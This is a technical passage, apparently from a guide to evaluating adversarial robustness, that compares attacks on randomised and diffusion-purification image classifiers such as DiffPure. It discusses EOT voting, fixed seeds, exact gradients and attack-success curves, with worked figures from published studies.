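Voting over many draws makes false successes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Addepalli and colleagues estimate that a vote over 100 draws has at most a 0.45% chance of giving the wrong class for an image they count as correct. At that rate, 50 checks would produce at least one false success about 20% of the time.

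### The case for scoring an averaged classifier

In *Stochastic Security*, Mitch Hill, Jonathan Mitchell and Song-Chun Zhu argue that a fair evaluation of a random defence should score its average output,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[f(t(x))],$$

where $f$ returns logits. $F$ is a deterministic classifier even though $t$ is random. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the average of $H$ draws approaches it as $H$ grows.

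Hill and colleagues' defence uses a generative model to make 1,500 small, partly random updates to an image before classifying it. For many images, the label varied when they averaged about ten draws but was consistently correct with about 150. Evaluations at the time typically used one draw, or the same 10 to 30 that the attack used to estimate its gradients. Hill and colleagues argue that with so few draws, a borderline image can be misclassified by chance and counted as adversarial.

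Using 150 draws at every attack step would have taken too much computation, so the attack used 15 to compute the gradient and check for misclassification. When the 15-draw average gave the wrong label, the attack drew 150 more and counted a success only if their average was wrong too. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and five restarts of 50 steps, the attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.1% to 54.9%.

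Even this procedure can record a false success by chance. Suppose the true class leads by 0.2 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across draws. The average of 15 draws gives the wrong label 22% of the time, and the average of 150 does so 0.7% of the time. If the image stays that close to the boundary throughout the attack, five restarts of 50 steps check it about 250 times, and the probability that it fails both tests at least once is about one in three. Hill and colleagues suspect that leftover randomness caused some of the breaks in their longest attacks. A final test on 150 new draws would bring the chance of a false success back to 0.7%.

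In practice, the deployed system may not average that many draws. With this defence, averaging 150 draws takes 225,000 image updates per classification. If the system will use ten draws, the evaluation should include the errors of a ten-draw average.

### Attackers who try again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite position in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They consider an attacker who needs only one error and can easily submit the same image repeatedly with little risk. This attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients or scores.

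If a random defence labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it labels all $N$ submissions of that image correctly with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.99$, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 submissions. If the defence instead fixes its random numbers once and reuses them for every prediction, it labels each image either always correctly or always incorrectly, so its expected accuracy over the test set stays at the average of $p$ however often the attacker resubmits. Since $p^N$ is never larger than $p$, the random version cannot do better than the fixed one against this attacker, and it does worse on every image that it labels correctly only some of the time.

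Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. They ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, without optimising any perturbation, and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of submissions grew, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used, while the accuracy of the version with fixed noise stayed level.

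An evaluator needs many draws to estimate this kind of weakness. Ten predictions on an image with $p = 0.99$ have a 90% chance of containing no errors, which would suggest that the image survives any number of submissions. Raising an estimate of $p$ to the power $N$ therefore tends to overstate robustness. It is safer to collect many more than $N$ predictions and split them into groups of $N$, much as Lucas and colleagues grouped their votes.

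*ADS-C* (2026) addresses the same concern in a defence meant to stop people from copying a classifier by training on its outputs. It alters each output by a fixed rule for that input, because an attacker could remove fresh noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. In image defences, fixing the randomness per input can create another weakness. If the seed depends on the exact pixel values, an attacker can change one pixel by one level and submit almost the same image with a new draw. A single noise set shared by all images avoids this.

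The two positions can be reconciled. Averaging pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, so resubmitting helps an attacker only on borderline images. The image above, with a 0.7% chance of error after 150 draws, still has about a 50% chance of being misclassified at least once in 100 submissions. The evaluator should report accuracy over repeated submissions for a filter that lets people resubmit the same picture, and the ordinary score on fresh draws for a system that blocks repeats or acts on the first answer.

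### Fix the seed and attack again

An evaluator can test whether randomness protects a classifier by removing the randomness and repeating the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend this first as a check on the attack itself, since an attack that fails against a single known draw is probably faulty. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence. They found that the loss had large spikes with the randomness on but was smooth with it off, so the randomness, rather than the model itself, had made the gradients unstable.

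Lucas and colleagues built fixed-seed versions of three random defences and attacked the random and fixed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10. The two versions of randomised smoothing were equally accurate under attack once each vote used about five noisy copies of the image. They attribute the robustness to combining predictions from several nearby points, which doesn't require new noise each time. A defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model also performed almost identically with random and fixed noise.

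The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. The attack was the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

| Noise used by DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 67% |
| Two seeds in alternation | 83% |
| Unrestricted | 88% |

With three seeds in rotation, accuracy matched that of the unrestricted version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning process, since one seed keeps 76% of it, but that is generous given the 21-point loss. The 16-point gain from one seed to two is also suspicious, because an attacker who knows both seeds can average the two gradients exactly. The gain may only show that this attack works poorly when the noise changes between steps. Stronger attacks on diffusion purification exist, including *DiffAttack* (2023),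 so none of the three figures is a reliable measure of robustness.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that randomness is the main source of robustness. In its experiments, two purifiers lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew all the exact random values the defence would use, including, for one purifier, the noise drawn during cleaning.

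The two studies may not have fixed the same things. Lucas and colleagues treat the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but its cleaning stage solves a stochastic equation. Yuezhang and Wei (2025) describe a common type of purifier as deterministic only after fixing a long list of noise vectors, including some drawn during cleaning. If the seed in the 2023 test left any of that noise free, 67% is too high for a fully deterministic version. The 2024 result is also limited, because an attacker who knows the draw is stronger than a white-box attacker. Easy success against each known draw does not show that one perturbation can defeat most draws at once.

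The earlier example of a defence that shifts images left or right shows why comparing against a single fixed draw can be misleading. The margin was $2 - 3d$ after a left shift and $1 + d$ after a right shift. The attacker can choose any $d$ between -1.2 and 1.2.

| Version of the defence | Accuracy at the attacker's best $d$ |
|---|---|
| Always shift left | 0% |
| Always shift right | 0% |
| Choose at random, predict once | 50% |
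| Average the logits of both shifts | 100% |

A random shift works better here than either fixed shift because the attacker must choose $d$ before the defence draws a shift. Averaging over both shifts works better still, and it is deterministic. A useful test therefore compares the random defence with one fixed draw and with an average over several fixed draws. If the average matches the random defence under a strong attack, the benefit comes from combining predictions.

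Where the design allows it, an evaluator can also switch the noise off. Addepalli and colleagues report such a test against six attacks on CIFAR-10. Their noise raised accuracy under attack from 50.6% to 51.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 77.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 25.57% with or without the noise. The noise was more useful for rejecting images on which the draws disagreed. With rejection, accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images under attack was 56.2%, compared with 53.0% for the best adversarially trained network that rejected images by confidence.

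Fixing the seed makes a defence easier to test, for instance with a grid search over a few directions, but it can invalidate the certificate that randomised smoothing can provide. This certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the label will not change within a given distance, and it requires the noisy copies to be a fair random sample around the submitted image. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can choose an image to suit those particular copies, so the guarantee no longer holds. Lucas and colleagues found that knowing the noise gave PGD almost no advantage once the vote used five copies, but that experimental result covers only one attack and cannot replace the proof.

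### Robustness traded for invariance

Gao and colleagues offer a reason why randomness often helps so little. They call a classifier invariant to a defence's random transformations if none of them changes the label it gives an image. Designers usually train for invariance, because the transformations would otherwise ruin accuracy on clean images. But a perfectly invariant classifier gives every image, adversarial or clean, the same label it would give without the defence.

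They illustrate this with images that consist of a single number $x$. The two classes have labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ and are equally common, and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$. An attacker can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ towards the wrong class. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack is

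$$\frac{\Phi(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi(1)},$$

which is 0.69/0.84, or 0.82, at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$ before classification. The total spread becomes $s = \sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and both classes move up by 1. If the classifier still returns the sign, the share is

$$\frac{\Phi(-\epsilon/s) + \Phi((2-\epsilon)/s)}{\Phi(0) + \Phi(2/s)}.$$

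With $\sigma = 1$ this is 0.86, so the defence appears to help. Retraining moves the decision threshold from 0 to 1 to cancel the shift, and the share becomes

$$\frac{\Phi((1-\epsilon)/s)}{\Phi(1/s)} = 0.84.$$

If the defence then takes a majority vote over many draws, the remaining noise cancels out and the defence behaves like the undefended classifier, with the same share of 0.82.

The shares hide something that the separate accuracies make plain.

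| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share that stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Noise, no retraining | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Noise, retrained | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Retrained, majority vote | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Noise lowers accuracy under attack from 0.69 to 0.61. The share in the last column rises only because clean accuracy falls by a larger proportion. Since that share is one minus the attack success rate, a paper that reported only attack success would rank the worst classifier in the table first.

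Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting, the defence provides strictly less robustness as invariance rises. The proof does not cover deep networks, so they tested the idea on Imagenette, scoring every image by majority vote over 500 predictions. With up to six of BaRT's random transformations, fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and attack success rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning and were much more effective afterwards.

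Some of the resistance before fine-tuning may have come from noisier gradients weakening the attack. Even so, an evaluator should attack the version that people would deploy, after fine-tuning and with its full vote. Results from a less invariant version may look better only because that version already makes more mistakes.

Gao and colleagues do not rule out that randomness can help. They suggest dividing a task into independent parts, each sufficient for a good prediction, and choosing among them at random. An attacker would then have to defeat all the parts at once, and the classifier would not need to make extra errors on clean images.

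### Certificates and attackers with few queries

Certificates, which hold against any later attack, are the clearest remaining argument for randomness.

Randomness can also help against attackers who cannot see the model and have a limited number of queries. These attackers change an image slightly, compare the scores before and after, and keep changes that seem to help. Noise in the scores leads them to accept bad changes and reject good ones. They can reduce the noise by querying each image ten times and averaging the scores, but 1,000 queries then cover only 100 images.

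*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) compared defences against attackers limited to 1,000 queries per image. The paper's own defence, GCD, is deterministic. It keeps the predicted label but adjusts the returned probabilities to point the attacker in a poor direction. AAA also reshapes the scores without relying on noise. The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 network. The Square and Bandit columns use L-infinity and L2 budgets, and BruSLe limits the number of changed pixels.

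| Defence | Square | Bandit | BruSLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| Random noise on the image | 80.5% | 11.6% | 82.9% |
| Random noise on the logits | 64.1% | 12.5% | 68.6% |
| Random scaling of the logits | 47.3% | 4.2% | 51.8% |
| AAA | 43.4% | 3.3% | 66.8% |
| GCD | 30.7% | 0.9% | 38.6% |

Random defences stopped many attacks, especially Bandit, which estimates gradients. But adding noise to the image did not help against BruSLe, and GCD did best in all three columns. On an ImageNet transformer network, random scaling did slightly better than AAA and GCD against an L2 version of Square, with attack success of 10.3%, compared with 10.9% for AAA and 12.4% for GCD.

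Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square on the transformer. The first, which averages ten responses, had a success rate of 36.2% against random scaling and 24.0% against GCD. The other, which reverses direction when progress stalls, had a success rate of 23.6% against random scaling and 30.1% against GCD. They rank each defence by the higher of its two rates. This underestimates an attacker who tries both versions, because the two may succeed on different images.

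None of this applies to a white-box attacker. GCD leaves the classifier's labels unchanged, so anyone with the weights can ignore the altered scores and attack the original network. Black-box results for random defences need similar care. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that its random defence kept 81.8% accuracy under Square Attack, down from 86.8% on clean images, and presents this as a complement to its white-box tests. Square Attack usually helps expose gradient masking, but random scores interfere with its search. The small drop is therefore reasonable evidence of protection against attackers with few queries, but only weak evidence of protection against an attacker who can average gradients over thousands of draws.

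## Attack a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model

DiffPure, one of the defences in the fixed-seed tests, is random, extremely deep and slow to run. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. Stronger attacks later reversed that order. Several teams attacked DiffPure on the same dataset at the same budget, so their results help to show how much each part of an attack contributes.

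DiffPure first mixes the image $x'$ with noise:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses the first 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise levels, which makes $a$ about 0.90 and gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.32. The model works with pixel values between -1 and 1, and on that scale a budget of 8/255 is about 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore roughly five times the largest change the attacker can make to any value. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

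Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer. The proof does not show that they are close enough after 100 levels of noise, and adding more would erase the content of the picture. A second theorem limits the distance between the cleaned image and the original. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that this limit is always larger than the attacker's change, so it doesn't guarantee that the cleaning removes anything.

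### Getting a gradient through the cleaning

Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's intermediate results, and DiffPure runs a deep network 100 times for one prediction. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 cleaning steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. Attackers have found several ways around this limit.

The attack that takes the least compute is BPDA with the identity standing in for the cleaner on the backward pass. It left 81.4% accuracy, well above the 70.6% that Nie and colleagues got with their own gradients, even though cleaned images look much like the originals. A function can return nearly its input and still have a derivative far from the identity. Suppose natural images lie on a horizontal line, and the cleaner maps any point $(a, b)$ to $(a, 0)$, so it returns every natural image unchanged. If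 the classifier's gradient is $(1, 10)$, an identity attack with an L2 budget of 1 uses nearly all of it to change $b$, which the cleaner erases, and moves $a$ by only 0.1. The true gradient through the cleaner is $(1, 0)$, which moves $a$ by 1. For a purifier, the evaluator therefore needs to check that small changes to $x$ survive the cleaning, as well as that $g(x)$ is close to $x$.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method for their main results. It treats the cleaning as a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a related equation backwards, from the cleaned image to the noisy one. It needs little memory because it reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient would be exact with infinitely small steps, but a computer has to take finite ones. Suppose one step turns a number $x$ into $x - 0.1x^3$. From $x = 1$ it gives 0.9, and the true slope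 is $1 - 0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.7$. A simple adjoint solver works backwards from 0.9 alone, so it estimates the slope as $1 - 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.757$, which is 8% too high. It also estimates the starting value as $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.973$ instead of 1, and the next backward step begins from that wrong value.

Lee and Kim found that the adjoint method had also overstated the robustness of SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion. With adjoint gradients, SODEF appeared to raise its underlying network's accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 57.8%. With exact gradients, accuracy was only 49.3%, so the defence had made the network weaker.

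Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of 100 small ones, so backpropagating through it fits in memory. This gives the exact gradient of the surrogate, which differs slightly from the real defence. The attacker then tests the finished image on the real defence. In most of their tests, adding steps to the surrogate made the attack slightly stronger.

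The exact gradient is also within reach. *DiffAttack* describes a segment-by-segment method, a form of a general technique called gradient checkpointing:

1. Run the whole defence forwards and save only the image after each step.
2. Take the last step, rerun it from its saved input, and backpropagate through that step alone.
3. Discard the step's intermediate results and repeat with the step before it.

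A hundred saved CIFAR-10 images take up little more than a megabyte. With this method, DiffAttack could backpropagate through 1,000 steps on a graphics card where the ordinary method failed at 30. The method adds one forward pass per step, which must use the same random numbers as the original pass, or the gradient will be for a different random draw.

Exact gradients still take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step against a defence with 100 cleaning steps, or 400,000 runs of the diffusion network for each image. At 1,000 runs a second, 512 images would take 57 hours, not counting the backward passes.

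### From 71% to 46%

Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the attack. The table shows the accuracy of the smaller of two standard classifiers on images cleaned by DiffPure. The top-left number comes from Nie and colleagues.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Surrogate | 63.6% | 46.8% |

The better gradient lowered accuracy by 7 points under AutoAttack and by 28 under PGD. AutoAttack was the stronger attack with adjoint gradients, so an evaluator who compared the two attacks before fixing the gradient would have kept the wrong one. AutoAttack's early stopping, which also hurt it against other random defences, is a likely reason it gained so little. Its special mode for random defences doesn't solve the problem, because Nie and colleagues sometimes found it weaker than the standard mode, according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness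 of Diffusion-Based Purification*.

Results with the larger classifier show how the measured accuracy fell over time.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 66.06% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | Exact | Self-adjusting PGD with an extra loss | 45.31% |
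| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | 45.83% |

About 5 points of Lee and Kim's 20-point drop came from the surrogate gradient and 15 from replacing AutoAttack with PGD, if the changes are made in that order. Li and colleagues achieved a further drop of 5 points. They used the same numbers of steps and draws as Lee and Kim, so the main difference is the exact gradient. Each team tested 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the size of this further drop is uncertain.

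An attack with exact gradients also needs enough steps and draws. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation that also used exact gradients but left 53.5% accuracy, which they attribute to too few steps or draws. Their own attack seems to have levelled off, since doubling the draws left 45.6% accuracy and doubling the steps left 46.2%.

DiffAttack had reached almost the same accuracy a year earlier with a more elaborate objective. To counter vanishing and exploding gradients, it adds a second loss at intermediate cleaning steps:

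$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[w_t \, d(x_t, \hat{x}_t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ on the way up, $\hat{x}_t$ is the image at the same level on the way down, $d$ is a distance and $w_t$ a weight. Raising this loss makes the diffusion model reconstruct the image badly. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the attack damages the reconstruction without pushing it towards a wrong label.

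Li and colleagues' ordinary PGD attack did as well as DiffAttack, so the extra loss may add little once the gradient is exact. The comparison is rough, though. DiffAttack's main CIFAR-10 accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that it was tested on about 128 images. The standard error would then be over 4 percentage points.

Better attacks also reduced the measured benefit of randomness. Nie and colleagues found that a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise during cleaning had an accuracy of only 39.9%, 31 points below the random version. Using exact gradients, Li and colleagues measured 41.2% for a similar cleaner without fresh noise and 45.8% for the random one. Most of the original gap probably came from an attack that worked poorly against random cleaning.

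The long chain of cleaning steps also gave little protection. For the version without fresh noise, cutting the steps from 100 to five raised robust accuracy only from 41.2% to 42.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Attacking the five-step defence takes a twentieth of the computing time, which makes it much easier for others to check.

### When the draws need different changes

An averaged gradient can fail even if every gradient in it is exact. Suppose the defence fails on half of its random draws when the attacker's change $d$ exceeds 1 and on the other half when $d$ is below -1, and the two halves have equal and opposite gradients at $d = 0$. The average is zero, so the attack stays at $d = 0$ and fools no draws, although moving far enough in either direction would fool half of them. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gradient dilemma and attacks only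 the draws that share a weakness.

Each iteration of their attack cleans the current image ten times and computes the classifier's loss and gradient at each cleaned image. It then looks for one shared change that would fool as many draws as possible, using a linear approximation that needs no further runs of the network. Draws that this change would probably fool get a high weight $q_i$, and the others get a low one. The attack wants the weighted sum of the full gradients, but computing it would take ten backward passes through the cleaning. DiffHammer uses one:

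$$\sum_i q_i \, J_i^\top g_i \;\approx\; \hat{J}^\top \sum_i q_i \, g_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the classifier's gradient at the $i$th cleaned image, $J_i$ is the derivative of that cleaning run, and $\hat{J}$ is the derivative of one representative run.

DiffHammer drops the difficult draws, which better suits an attacker who can resubmit or who wants the highest average error rate. The hinge in the combined EOT loop has nearly the opposite effect, which suits an attacker who needs the image to work almost every time.

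Wang and colleagues made ten predictions for each of 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with the larger classifier behind DiffPure.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Correct on all ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| BPDA with the identity | 70.7% | 36.7% |
| Adjoint gradients | 58.6% | 32.0% |
| AutoAttack with DiffAttack's loss | 57.6% | 33.8% |
| PGD | 52.7% | 31.1% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% |

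DiffHammer is clearly the strongest attack in the table, and it usually came close to its best result within 30 iterations. Its 10-point lead over PGD is probably overstated, because the PGD attack of Li and colleagues left 45.8%. Wang and colleagues used half as many draws per step and three short runs of 50 steps, and they took gradients from a surrogate with ten cleaning steps while the defence used 20. Their DiffPure also had fewer cleaning steps than the one Li and colleagues attacked, so the two PGD results are not strictly comparable.

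In *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues lowered accuracy further, from 42.5% to 39.0%, by computing the weighted gradient through all ten cleaning runs instead of one, which took about ten times as much computation. When they ignored the cleaning on the backward pass, accuracy rose by 27 points. Differentiating through the cleaning stage therefore affects accuracy much more than using ten runs instead of one.

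The last column describes an attacker with ten submissions. DiffPure mislabels nearly a quarter of unmodified images at least once in ten tries, so part of the drop to 22.7% comes from its ordinary instability. In this test, 46% of attacked images also fooled the defence on some draws but not on others.

Both columns may be somewhat too low. The algorithm tests the image on new draws in every iteration and returns the lowest score. If it does this separately for each image, as the pseudocode indicates, that score partly reflects lucky draws. An image that fools the defence half the time on average has about an 80% chance of being misclassified in at least nine of its ten predictions in at least one of 150 iterations. The bias affects every attack that uses the same scoring, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Rescoring the images on new draws would remove the bias.

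### Voting, and changes outside the norm budget

A purifier can reduce the risk from resubmission by cleaning the image several times and taking a vote. When Wang and colleagues tested DiffSmooth, a defence that votes, DiffHammer's lead over PGD shrank to about 3 points at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 2 points at 1.0. Voting made the draws agree more, which left less for a selective attack to exploit. However, it multiplies the computation needed for every prediction. Lee and Kim also found that combining several cleaning runs raised DiffPure's clean accuracy but left its accuracy under attack about the same.

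In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) question the basic idea of purification, which is that the diffusion model moves an adversarial image back towards natural ones so that the classifier sees something close to a clean picture. They argue that a gradient attack on the whole system mainly targets the diffusion model and steers it into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. They attribute the apparent robustness of purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests that clean each adversarial image only once. According to *DiffBreak*, the defence fails when an evaluation accounts for its randomness and for attackers resubmitting the same image.

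They also adapted a method for removing watermarks from deepfakes into an attack that defeats purification under a majority vote. This result is not comparable with the sequence that began at 71.29%, because the attack limits its changes by a measure of perceived similarity instead of an L-infinity or L2 norm. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes across the image, such as a gradual shift in brightness, which can look minor and still change many pixel values by more than 8/255. The attack still matters if the concern is altered images that look normal to people.

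*TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that optimises the image using a diffusion model, and tests it against this low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10. Two standard purifiers, including a version of DiffPure, had 0.0% accuracy under the attack, while TARO's method kept substantial accuracy. The attack took 100 steps with 20 draws each, on 64 images and in three trials. With so few images, a defence that scores zero could still have a true accuracy of more than 4%, and moderate differences between defences could easily be due to chance.

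TARO's designers also tested it on adversarial images made against DiffPure, and it again did well. This was an oblivious attack, so its failure is little evidence that TARO is robust. If it had succeeded more often than the direct attack, that would have suggested a problem with TARO's gradients.

### Which claims outsiders have tested

DiffPure has had more outside scrutiny than most defences, and later results contradict its two main comparisons with adversarial training. Lee and Kim measured 46.8% robust accuracy for DiffPure with the smaller classifier, while adversarially trained networks of the same size kept 61% to 63% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 40.9% to 28.1%, below the 37.9% that Nie and colleagues reported for an adversarially trained network.

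Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found the reverse. Putting DiffPure in front of one such network lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, and adding more noise lowered it to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues got the same result with two other networks. The accuracy of one fell from 60.0% to between 52% and 54%, depending on the attack.

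GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, shows how a weak attack can hide a harmful design choice. It cleans the image several times and guides each run to keep the result similar to the submitted image. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance, with guidance based on squared error, and with guidance based on SSIM, a similarity measure that compares local structure.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
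|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The stronger attack shows that guidance removes most of the protection, probably because it helps to preserve the adversarial change in the submitted picture. Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a designer who tested only with BPDA would sensibly choose SSIM for its clean accuracy.

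The evidence for newer purifiers comes mainly from their designers' tests. Lee and Kim proposed one that cleans the image eight times with gradually increasing noise and averages ten runs. They report 55.8% accuracy with the smaller classifier, but their attack used surrogate gradients, and exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy further than surrogate gradients did. Li and colleagues proposed ADBM, which retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. They tested ADBM and DiffPure with the same exact-gradient attack, so their comparison is fairer than most, although ADBM, which did better, is their own defence.

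### The case for purification

An undefended network scores 0% at 8/255, while DiffPure still gets about 40% of single predictions right under the strongest attacks described here that stay within that budget. Further attacks may lower the figure, as DiffHammer did when it used a different objective and went below the 46% plateau that Li and colleagues had found. But the drops have become smaller since 2023, and no attack in these studies has brought DiffPure's accuracy close to zero within the norm budget.

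Purification also requires neither retraining the classifier nor knowing the attacker's norm in advance. Li and colleagues compared purification with networks adversarially trained only on L-infinity attacks. The table includes the one that did best at 8/255. They tested that network with AutoAttack and the purifiers with their own attack, using five cleaning steps.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
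|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows large changes to a few values. Adversarial training does far better than purification against the attack used in training and far worse against the other two. This favours purification when the defender cannot predict the kind of change. The comparison does not include a network trained against all three norms, which would have been a stronger baseline.

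## Read the attack-success curves

Each accuracy in the comparison of purifiers comes from an attack with a single budget, number of steps and number of random draws. An attack-success curve shows how the attack's success changes as the evaluator varies one of these settings and keeps the rest fixed. An evaluation needs four curves for a random defence, but only the first three for a deterministic one.

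| Success plotted against | What the curve can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How close images lie to an error, and impossible results | Whether a better attack would raise the whole curve |
| Iterations | An attack that stopped too early | A loss or gradient that is wrong at every step |
| Restarts | Images that break only from some starting points | A mistake that every run repeats |
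| Draws per step | A gradient estimate that is still too noisy | A gradient that is wrong on every draw |

Many papers plot robust accuracy instead, which falls as attack success rises. The horizontal axis of the last three curves should double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

### The whole budget curve from one experiment

The Carlini-Wagner attack returns the smallest successful change it found for each image, so a single experiment gives the success rate at every budget. The evaluator sorts these changes by size and, for each budget, calculates the share of images whose change is within it. Croce and colleagues point out that PGD needs a new run for each budget, but Carlini and colleagues suggest reducing the work with a binary search over the budget for each image.

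Suppose the attack runs on ten images that network A classifies correctly. It finds adversarial examples for nine of them, at L2 distances of 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62, 0.90 and 1.40, and none for the tenth. The curve rises by 10 percentage points at each distance, reaches 90% at 1.40 and stays there. The tenth image still counts in the total, as if its distance were beyond the end of the axis. Dropping it would make the curve end at 100% and hide the failure.

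On network B the distances are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.40, 0.45, 0.90, 1.20 and 1.58, again with one failure.

| L2 budget | Network A, images broken | Network B, images broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 70% |
| 2.0 | 90% | 90% |

Both networks have a median distance of 0.425 and a mean of 0.51 over the nine successes, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 breaks four images in ten on network B and none on network A. The mean also depends on how the script treats the failure. The mid-grey image that Carlini's program returns after a failure is about 14 away from a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Including that distance would raise the mean from 0.51 to about 1.9, so the failed attack would make the defence look more than three times as strong.

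The curve is only as accurate as the distances used to plot it, and a single attack can overestimate them. On an MNIST network that Croce and colleagues tested at an L2 budget of 2.5, the Carlini-Wagner attack left 55.2% accuracy, while PGD with 10,000 restarts left 24.8%. If another attack finds a closer adversarial example for an image, the evaluator should use that distance instead before sorting.

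### Curves that cross

The ranking of networks A and B reverses as the budget grows, so a paper that reported only one budget could make either look better. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting the whole curve for this reason. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) then found published CIFAR-10 networks whose curves cross. These were small networks with two convolutional layers, so their accuracies are low. The table converts the published error rates to accuracies.

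| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large-margin and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large-margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four defences at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are common in the literature. Risse and colleagues collected 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget.

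The usual budget can also favour defences trained for it. On MNIST that budget is 0.3 in L-infinity. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, note that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues beats their own binary model at 0.3, but the order would reverse at 0.35. Risse and colleagues saw a related pattern on two datasets, where the slope of the curve changed at about the training budget. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary only just past the budget.

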